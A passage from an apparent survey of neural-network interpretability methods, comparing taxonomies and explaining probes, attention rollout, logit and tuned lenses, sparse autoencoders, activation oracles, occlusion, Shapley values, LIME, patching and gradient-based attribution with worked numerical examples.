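This is a good argument against making technique the first division, but technique still matters within each column. Occlusion and plain gradients both score input features, so a user has to choose between them on other grounds, such as compute. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gradient takes one or a few forward and backward passes, while perturbing features one at a time takes at least one run per feature. They also acknowledge that their three techniques leave out some methods, including sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features.

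*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines attribution more narrowly, as dividing a single prediction into contributions from its features. Influence functions fall outside this definition because they score training examples. The survey also separates attribution from *causal effect*, meaning the change in a prediction when someone intervenes on a feature. By this standard, all gradient-based methods and most other attribution methods measure only association. Their scores have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, and authors rarely state these assumptions. The distinction between association and causation therefore does not match the one between backward and forward methods.

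### The axes of recent surveys

Two recent surveys of explanation methods do not use direction as a main axis. In one, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) classify methods by *scope* (local or global), *applicability* (to any model or only to certain types) and *implementation stage* (built into the model or post-hoc).

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 studies of AI for analysing tissue images. It uses the same three axes under slightly different names. Below these axes, it sorts methods into five families, based on backpropagation, perturbation, features, concepts and examples. Only the backpropagation family is defined by the direction of the pass.

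Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches to building taxonomies, one of which has these axes at its core. The approach closest to a division by direction groups methods by how they function. It separates methods that perturb the input from those that "leverage structure", for instance by examining gradients. Speith recommends this approach for people who develop new methods, since they need to know how existing ones work. For people choosing a method for an application, he suggests a taxonomy based on results, such as feature scores or examples.

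The distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods may also be more useful in practice than the direction of the pass, because it separates methods by the access they need. As Innani and colleagues point out, perturbation methods can explain a commercial model whose internals the vendor keeps secret. A gradient method can't do this without access to the gradients, and a probe can't either, even though it never runs a backward pass, because it needs the model's activations.

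### Eight methods in six schemes

The table below shows where each scheme places eight methods. Entries in brackets follow from a scheme's definitions where its source doesn't clearly place the method, and a dash means that the scheme has no clear place for it.

| Method | Søgaard | Du and colleagues | Löffler and colleagues | Barbiero and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Innani and colleagues |
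|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Forward | (Global, representations) | — | — | — | — |
| Attention | Forward | Intrinsic | — | — | — | Backpropagation |
| Occlusion | (Forward) | Model-agnostic, perturbation | (Perturbation) | Forward | Features, perturbation | Perturbation |
| LIME | Forward | Model-agnostic, approximation | Perturbation | Model-agnostic | Features, linear approximation | Perturbation |
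| Plain gradient | Backward | Back-propagation | Gradient | Backward | Features, gradient | (Backpropagation) |
| LRP | Backward | Back-propagation | Propagation | (Forward) | Features, related to gradient | Backpropagation |
| Grad-CAM | (Backward) | (Back-propagation or intermediate layers) | (Gradient) | Backward | Features, gradient | Backpropagation |
| Influence functions | Forward | — | — | (Backward) | Training data, gradient | — |

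The schemes use different names for their categories but don't differ in where they place occlusion and plain gradients. None of them treats LIME as needing a backward pass, but some classify it by its altered inputs and others by the linear model it fits. Zhang and colleagues put LIME under approximation but accept that perturbation would also be reasonable.

Attention has three labels. Søgaard calls it forward because a forward pass computes the weights, and Du and colleagues call it intrinsic because the weights belong to the model. Innani and colleagues also note that attention comes from the forward pass, but they place it in the backpropagation family "for organisational convenience", since both kinds of method use a model's internal parts. Readers therefore can't tell from their label which pass a method needs.

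Disagreements about LRP come from whether "backward" is defined by the direction in which scores move or by the use of derivatives. LRP sends scores backwards, but they aren't derivatives of a loss, so it counts as forward under the formula from Barbiero and colleagues. Grad-CAM is hard to place in the scheme of Du and colleagues because it combines gradients with the activations of an intermediate layer. Søgaard seems to classify influence functions by the output they explain, while Zhang and colleagues classify them by how they are calculated.

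Most of the schemes leave out probes because the schemes mainly cover methods that explain a prediction or assign credit for it. A probe may find information in a layer's activations that plays no part in the network's prediction.

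## Methods that read or alter the forward pass

Explanation methods that use no backward pass work in two ways. Some read values that the network computes on an ordinary run. Others change an input or an activation, run the network again and compare the outputs. Only the second approach tests directly whether a value affects the output.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is the simplest kind of probing classifier. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

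softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of one layer's activations, and W and b are the probe's own weights and biases. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the trained network on labelled examples, records h for each one, and adjusts W and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once.

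One experiment used linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 main blocks of layers. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the test images. The error was 94% after the first block and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. The classes therefore became easier to separate linearly with depth, although training directly optimized separability only at the final layer.

Later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones, because each layer computes its activations from the layer below. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as computer code. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph. A probe likewise measures how easily a linear function can extract a property from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the property is linearly predictable from that layer,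 with the measured accuracy, on inputs like those in the sample.

A probe can succeed even if the network didn't learn the property during training, so its result needs a comparison with an untrained network. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a higher layer, even though the weights were still random.

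### Control tasks

A probe has weights of its own, so it may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A probe could do well just by identifying the word and memorising its usual tag.

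A *control task* for a probe gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammatical information doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe can only memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
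| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it memorises far more of the random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units restores much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

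Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested it was the most selective. The paper argues that a representation may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. If the activations identify the word, they contain everything that determines its random tag. Low selectivity therefore leaves the source of a probe's accuracy uncertain and doesn't prove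 that the property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a patch made with a given hidden state would succeed. Patches made with states from early in the model's written reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

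### Information that the network doesn't use

A selective probe can still find information that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the small network from the first section had a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₂), with an output weight of 0. For any positive x₂, a probe could read x₂ exactly from h₃ without memorising anything, even though h₃ contributes nothing to y. The probe's accuracy would show that the layer contains x₂, but not how the network computes y.

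*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which a linear probe predicted from a language model's hidden states whether its answer was correct. The confidence that the language model wrote down gave almost no information about correctness. The information in the hidden states might still have affected other parts of the output, but a probe cannot determine whether it did.

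This objection applies to every method that only reads activations. The usual remedy is to change the activation that contains the information and see whether the output changes.

### Attention weights

Attention weights seem less open to the objection because the network uses them to scale other values during the forward pass. But a large weight on a token doesn't necessarily mean the token had a large effect on the prediction.

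In a transformer with many layers, the weights in one layer describe how it mixes representations that earlier layers have already mixed. *Attention roll-out* combines the layers. Let Wₗ be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over its heads, where row i lists how much position i takes from each position. Each layer also adds its input to its output, which preserves part of what was already there. Roll-out represents this by averaging the table with the identity matrix I, a table in which every position takes everything from itself:

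- Aₗ = ½Wₗ + ½I
- R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁

Suppose a model has two layers and reads two tokens. The second position's attention weights on the first position and itself are 0.4 and 0.6 in the first layer, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. Averaging with the identity matrix I changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.3 and 0.7. The first position attends only to itself, so roll-out attributes 0.3·1 + 0.7·0.2 = 0.44 of the second position's final representation to the first token and 0.56 to the second.

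Attention rollout uses the model's attention weights and fits no additional parameters. It shows how attention would distribute information from the input tokens if each layer only mixed vectors. Real layers also transform the vectors they mix, and a token that accounts for a large share of a vector has no effect through it if later layers don't use that vector.

#### The dispute over attention as explanation

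The best-known tests of attention as an explanation concern an older architecture, in which a bidirectional recurrent network processes the text and a single attention layer weights its hidden states. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that, to count as an explanation, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should give different predictions.

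For the first requirement, they compared rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and the change in output after deleting each word. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. Their explanation is that a recurrent network's hidden state at one word also contains information about the others, so a weight on that state is not a weight on the word alone.

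To test the second requirement, they replaced the attention weights and recomputed the prediction. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 in both cases. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was medical records that the network classified as diabetic, where changing the attention usually did change the prediction.

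Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) accepted the first experiment but challenged the second, because Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without requiring that the part of the network that computes attention could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by fixing all the attention weights to be equal. F1, which combines the share of real positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. The paper concluded that the news articles could not show much about attention either way. It also retrained the original network from eight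 random starting points. For some kinds of text, the attention weights varied widely between runs, even though nothing in the training pushed them to differ.

Next they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records (F1) | Film reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
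| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The *adversarial network* in the last row is a complete second network, trained to match the original's predictions while using different attention. On film reviews, one such network reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with substantially different attention. The original's attention weights helped the simple model, but the adversarial weights were mostly poor guides for it. On one set of records about anaemia, both sets of weights worked equally well.

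These results show that the learned weights contain real information about which words matter, but not that the weights explain a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution about treating attention as the one faithful account. Their adversarial networks are weaker evidence against attention than they may seem, because a second network with different attention may work differently. Attention's low agreement with other measures is the stronger reason not to read a weight on a recurrent network's hidden state as the importance of the word at that position.

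*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, said the debate over whether attention is an explanation was unlikely to end soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested people's trust in a model on tasks where attention correlated well with feature importance, and still concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. Their experiments measured the effect on users, so they provide little evidence about whether the weights match the network's computation.

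### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens* shows which token a language model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Most transformers build up a hidden state by addition. If hₗ is the hidden state on entering layer l, and Fₗ is what that layer computes, then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the state with a function called LayerNorm. It then multiplies the result by the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which produces a score for every token. The logit lens applies these last two steps early:

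LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ)W_U

The logit lens decodes a hidden state with the model's own unembedding matrix, W_U, so it needs no training. A successful reading shows that the state favours certain tokens when decoded the way the model decodes its final state. In GPT-2, the readings move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

The logit lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens also gives some tokens consistently more probability than the final layer does, a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared in the paper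 differ by only 0.0068 bits.

These errors arise because layers may represent the same information differently. For example, ignoring LayerNorm, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, the scores for tokens A and B. If an early state is (1, 2), the logit lens gives B a probability of about 0.73. If the later layers add (3, 0) on every input, the final state is (4, 2), which gives A a probability of about 0.88. The lens reading is misleading because this early state could never have led to a final prediction of B.

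The *tuned lens* corrects for such differences by fitting a matrix Aₗ and a list of constants bₗ for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

In the example, bₗ would become (3, 0) and the lens would favour A straight away. Belrose and colleagues fit Aₗ and bₗ so that the lens's output matches the model's final output. Unlike a probe trained on human labels, the lens is therefore not trained to find facts that the final output doesn't reflect. It was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better.

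The tuned lens is evidence that a linear function can predict a model's final output from an intermediate state. The lens may rely on learned correlations between that state and computations the model has yet to carry out, so an accurate prediction doesn't establish that the model had already determined its output at that layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and lenses look for something chosen in advance, either a labelled property or a prediction over tokens. A *sparse autoencoder* has no labels. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A standard version computes

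- z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
- ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and adjusts its weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ⋯)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations h and their reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises the use of many dictionary entries, called *latents*, and λ sets its strength. For example, if the dictionary contains both axes and the diagonal, an autoencoder could build the activation (2, 2) from 2 units along each axis, for a total of 4, or from about 2.83 units along the diagonal, which incurs the smaller penalty.

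Researchers then have to work out what each latent represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly or having a language model summarise them. A latent that activates on references to Italy may detect something about Italy, but that label is a guess based on examples. The autoencoder itself shows only that a few learned directions can reconstruct the activations with a certain error.

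Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on latents than on ordinary activations. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had been on a front page or whether one statement followed from another. Most of the results come from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

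The comparison simulated a researcher who picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data and then measures its performance on new data. This avoids choosing a winner after seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoder probes also gave no consistent advantage when there were as few as two training examples, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when up to half of the training labels were corrupted. On eight tasks where the test data came from a different distribution, they often did worse than the ordinary probe.

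How well autoencoder probes appear to perform depends heavily on what they are compared with. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probes combine latents from every token, on 60 tasks, they beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, but only 8.7% of the time when the ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

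The latents did sometimes help find problems. Kantamneni and colleagues used one that was active on ungrammatical text to find errors in a well-known grammar dataset. It did considerably better than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled examples, although the ordinary probe could also have revealed that the labels contained errors. The descriptions of some other latents were inaccurate. One latent for "living room" separated English examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was detecting an English phrase more than a concept.

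This is good evidence against using these autoencoders as a general replacement for plain probes, but weaker evidence about whether latents correspond to the network's own concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of those concepts might improve probes only slightly. Conversely, a latent could make an excellent probe even if the network does not use it.

### Descriptions in words

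A more recent approach has a language model describe activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model, the *oracle*, to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, placeholder tokens and a question. During the oracle's forward pass, the method inserts the other model's activations at the placeholders. The training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions, predicting nearby tokens in the text that produced the activations, and answering questions about the instructions the other model received.

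*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied a version in which the oracle is a copy of the model under examination, with a small number of extra weights fitted by fine-tuning. The oracle receives a set of activations and a question. An answer about the topic of a text, for example, shows that the oracle can produce that answer from the activations and the question together, but a language model may also be able to guess it from the wording of the question. If the oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations. The paper distinguishes a concept's presence from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

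According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), *natural language autoencoders* consist of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second produces a reconstruction ĥ from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², the same squared distance that appears in the sparse autoencoder's objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that English replaces the learned dictionary, so nobody has to label latents afterwards.

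A description can be false and still allow a good reconstruction. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions make false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training doesn't make these claims less frequent. This is consistent with the objective, which rewards a description for helping to recover the activation but doesn't separately reward accuracy. The text can therefore serve partly as a code between the two copies. Errors in fluent text are also harder to notice than low probe accuracy.

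### Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

Methods that alter the input avoid the problem of unused information because they measure changes in the output. *Occlusion*, for example, replaces part of the input with a baseline and scores that part by how much the output falls. Metrics Lab's *Interpretable Deep Learning Part II* describes sliding a small black square across an image and measuring the model's score at each position.

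For the small network at (2, 1), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs, there are four possible runs:

| Inputs kept | Input to the network | z₁, z₂ | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 1) | 1, −1 | 3 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | −1, −3 | 0 |
| x₁ only | (2, 0) | 2, −2 | 6 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0, −4 | 0 |

Occlusion uses the first three. Removing x₁ lowers the score from 3 to 0, and removing x₂ raises it from 3 to 6, so the occlusion scores are (3, −3). The gradient at (2, 1) contains the same two numbers, but only by coincidence, because occlusion gives differences in score while the gradient gives slopes.

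The occlusion scores add up to 0, even though removing both inputs lowers the score by 3. These totals differ because the effect of one input depends on the other. x₂ lowers the score by 3 when x₁ is present and does nothing when x₁ is absent, but occlusion measures the effect of x₂ only when x₁ is present.

*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, average each input's contribution over both orders in which the inputs can be added, starting with neither. If x₁ comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 6, and x₂ then lowers it to 3. If x₂ comes first, it leaves the score at 0, and x₁ then raises it to 3. The average contribution of x₁ is (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5, and that of x₂ is (−3 + 0)/2 = −1.5. These add up to 3, the full difference between the original run and the baseline run.

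For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features. v(S) is the network's score when the features in S keep their values and the rest are set to their baselines, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a million for 20 features, so software normally estimates the values from a sample.

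LIME fits its simple additive model to runs like these. In its usual form it minimises

Σ π(s) · [v(s) − g(s)]²

plus a penalty that keeps g simple. Each s records which features an altered input retains, v(s) is the network's score and g(s) is the simple model's prediction. The weight π(s) is larger for inputs closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The same four runs are enough for LIME here. If π halves with each missing input, the weights for the rows of the table are 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the best fit has coefficients of 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The coefficients depend on how quickly π falls. Equal weights give (4.5, −1.5), which match the Shapley values. As the weights concentrate on the original input and its nearest neighbours, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores of (3, −3). With more than two features, equal weights don't generally give Shapley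 values, but a different choice of weights does.

The LIME fit also has an error, because no additive model can reproduce an effect of x₂ that depends on x₁. The fit predicts a score of about 3.33 for the original input, but the network's score is 3. A LIME explanation therefore describes the best simple approximation of the network near an input, while occlusion measures actual differences between runs.

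These methods have spread well beyond the researchers who build language models. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting language models. Researchers in other fields often chose LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) and rarely studied internal components. Calderon and Reichart think easy-to-use software is a likely reason.

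### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces an activation inside the network with one from another run. For example, a researcher studying how a language model recalls capital cities might take an activation from a run on a sentence about Italy and insert it into a run on the same sentence about France. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched activation is enough to cause that change in that context.

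In the small network, the input (2, 1) gives hidden activations (1, 0) and a score of 3, while (4, 1) gives (3, 1) and a score of 11. Inserting the second run's h₁ into the first run gives y = 3·3 + 2·0 = 9, an increase of 6. Inserting h₂ instead gives 3·1 + 2·1 = 5, an increase of 2. The two increases add up to the full difference of 8 because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden activations. When nonlinear layers follow the patch, the effects of separate patches need not add up.

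Patching also shows that the network does not use h₃ = ReLU(x₂), although a probe would recover x₂ from it with perfect accuracy. Replacing h₃ with any other value leaves the score at 3 because its output weight is 0.

In a large model, a replacement that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose two attention heads carry the same information and one is enough for the later layers. Replacing either head alone leaves the output unchanged, although replacing both would change it. A full search also takes many runs, one for each activation tested. Attribution patching takes fewer runs because it estimates the effects from a gradient.

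### Choosing what to put in

Every method of this kind measures the effect of replacing one value with another, so the result depends on the replacement. For the same small network and the same input, three baselines give three different explanations:

| Baseline for each input | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −3) | (4.5, −1.5) |
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−2.5, 1.5) |

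With a baseline of 0, x₁ raises the score and x₂ lowers it. Changing the baseline to 3 reverses both signs. Both results are correct, because an x₁ of 2 is high relative to 0 and low relative to 3. An explanation such as "x₁ contributed 3" is incomplete without the baseline.

Sometimes the task suggests a natural baseline, such as a drug dose of zero, but often it doesn't. Black pixels represent the absence of light, but covering a black cat with them may remove little of the evidence for the cat. Metrics Lab lists blurring and swapping in values from elsewhere in the image as alternatives. These remove different information. Blurring, for instance, destroys fine detail but keeps most of the colour.

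The same choice arises with activations. If an activation is usually around 5, the later layers have learned to work with a number near 5, so setting it to 0 may not be neutral. Belrose and colleagues criticize the logit lens on these grounds, since it can be described as setting all the later layers' updates to zero. They call zero a "somewhat arbitrary" replacement because the model may rely on the average update as a constant. The tuned lens replaces the zeros with learned constants bₗ.

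A poor replacement can also give the network an input unlike anything in its training data. If x₁ and x₂ had always been between 1 and 3 during training, three of the four runs in the earlier table would use inputs outside that range. The network would still return a score for each, but its training did not ensure that those scores would be sensible. A large change in the score might then reflect how unusual the altered input is more than how important the missing feature is.

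Taking replacement values from real examples keeps each feature within its normal range, but the combination can still be impossible. A medical record might combine one patient's age of six with another patient's retirement date. Patching carries the same risk. In the small network with the extra unit, the input (2, 1) gives hidden activations of (1, 0, 1). Inserting h₁ = 3 from the run on (4, 1) changes them to (3, 0, 1). No input can produce this combination, because a third activation of 1 requires x₂ = 1 and a first activation of 3 then requires x₁ = 4, but the input (4, 1) makes the second activation 1, not 0.

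Wiegreffe and Pinter raised this problem with the altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the network's own attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. When the output barely changes under such weights, this shows how the later layers respond to them, but it may reveal little about the conditions in which those layers normally operate.

### Observation and intervention

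Both groups of methods count as forward in Søgaard's scheme because they can work from recorded or repeated forward passes, without taking a derivative of the network under study. This holds even when they fit another model to the results.

These methods support different kinds of claim. Probes, attention roll-out, lenses, sparse autoencoders and verbal descriptions start from an observation of what the network computed, so they can establish that a value is present or that it varies with some property across a sample. Occlusion, Shapley values, LIME and patching start from an intervention, which is needed to establish that the output changes when a particular value replaces another. But an intervention doesn't show what the replaced value represented. If patching an activation changes an answer, one still needs to find out which of the many differences between the two runs the activation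 carried.

The boundary between reading and altering the forward pass isn't perfectly sharp. The logit lens reads a hidden state, but it gives the same result as running the model with the later layers' updates deleted. An activation oracle leaves the model under study unchanged but inserts that model's activations into its own forward pass.

Researchers can also combine reading and altering. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in a hidden state that most influenced the tuned lens, then removed them from the model's own hidden states. These directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output, which is evidence that the model used the information that the lens decoded.

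## Methods that send a signal back to the input

Every method in this section runs the network forward, places a number at the output, and passes it back through the layers until each input has a score. The methods differ in the rule they apply at each layer. Some pass back true derivatives, and others a different quantity.

### Plain gradients

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is w·I + b. The size of each weight in w then measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near a particular image I₀ it behaves almost as if it were:

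S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = dS/dI at I₀

One backward pass from the class score S computes w. It multiplies the signal by the weights at each weighted sum and by the gate at each ReLU. The saliency map uses the absolute values of w, so the small network's gradient of (3, −3) at (2, 1) becomes (3, 3). For a colour image, each pixel gets the largest absolute value among its three colour channels.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether these maps could locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. They extended the brightest part of each map to nearby pixels of similar colour and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the contest winner. However, the winner was trained on images with the objects' positions marked, while Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on class labels. The gradient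 therefore contains information about where an object is, although the colour step also contributed to the result.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in an image activated a given unit. The deconvnet keeps that unit's activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and sends this signal back through the layers to the image. Where the original network kept only the largest value in each small region (*max-pooling*), the deconvnet returns the signal to the position that held this value. It then sets negative signals to zero and applies the layer's weights in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus remove negative signals because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

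Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches an ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two ReLU rules and called the result *guided backpropagation*. If z is the ReLU's input on the forward pass and g is the signal arriving from above, the three rules are:

| Method | Signal passed below the ReLU |
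|---|---|
| Plain gradient | g if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvnet | g if g > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0 |

In the small network, a signal of 1 at the output becomes 3 and 2 at the hidden units. Both are positive, so the deconvnet passes both on and gives x₁ a score of 3 + 2 = 5 and x₂ a score of −3 + 2 = −1. These scores are the same for every input, because the calculation uses nothing from the forward pass. In a network with max-pooling, the scores do depend on the input, through the recorded positions. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without max-pooling, and the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable images from its higher layers. Adding the forward gate solved this problem.

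At (2, 1), guided backpropagation gives the same result as the gradient, (3, −3). The two methods differ when a hidden unit lowers the output. If the second output weight were −2 instead of 2, the gradient at (4, 1) would be (1, −5), but guided backpropagation would discard the −2 and return (3, −3). The explanation would leave out the second hidden unit's effect, even though that unit was active.

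Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet compute an "imputed version" of the gradient instead of the true one. Their evidence for guided backpropagation was that its pictures looked sharper, but sharper pictures don't necessarily describe the network more accurately.

### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to an input, while gradient times input estimates how much the input contributed. For the small network at (2, 1), the product is (3·2, −3·1) = (6, −3). *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The backward pass still computes true derivatives, and the method multiplies them by the input only at the end.

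These two scores add up to the output, 3, because with only the first gate open the network computes y = 3x₁ − 3x₂. At (4, 1) both gates are open and the network computes y = 5x₁ − x₂ − 8. Gradient times input then gives scores of 20 and −1, which add up to 19, while the output is 11. The difference of 8 comes from the bias, which the method leaves out.

### Saturation

A function *saturates* when it stops responding to an input that has already had its effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

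y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the ReLU's input is −1, so the gradient is 0. Gradient times input is therefore also 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a basic failure. Their requirement, *Sensitivity(a)*, is that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

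Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet also give 0 here, because the signal reaching the ReLU is −1 and both discard negative signals. Sundararajan and colleagues instead say that both methods pass signals only through ReLUs that are on, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet.

Occlusion handles this example correctly, since replacing x with 0 lowers y by 1. But Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it can fail when two inputs are redundant. Suppose y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs equal to 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1, so both get an occlusion score of 0. The gradient is also (0, 0). Saturation is therefore a problem for any method that relies only on small changes or on changes to one feature at a time, whether or not it uses a backward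 pass.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a related problem with thresholds, where a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the explanation. For y = ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.01.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), researchers developed *SmoothGrad* to deal with two problems, saturation and rapid local fluctuation in the derivative. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting maps:

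SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

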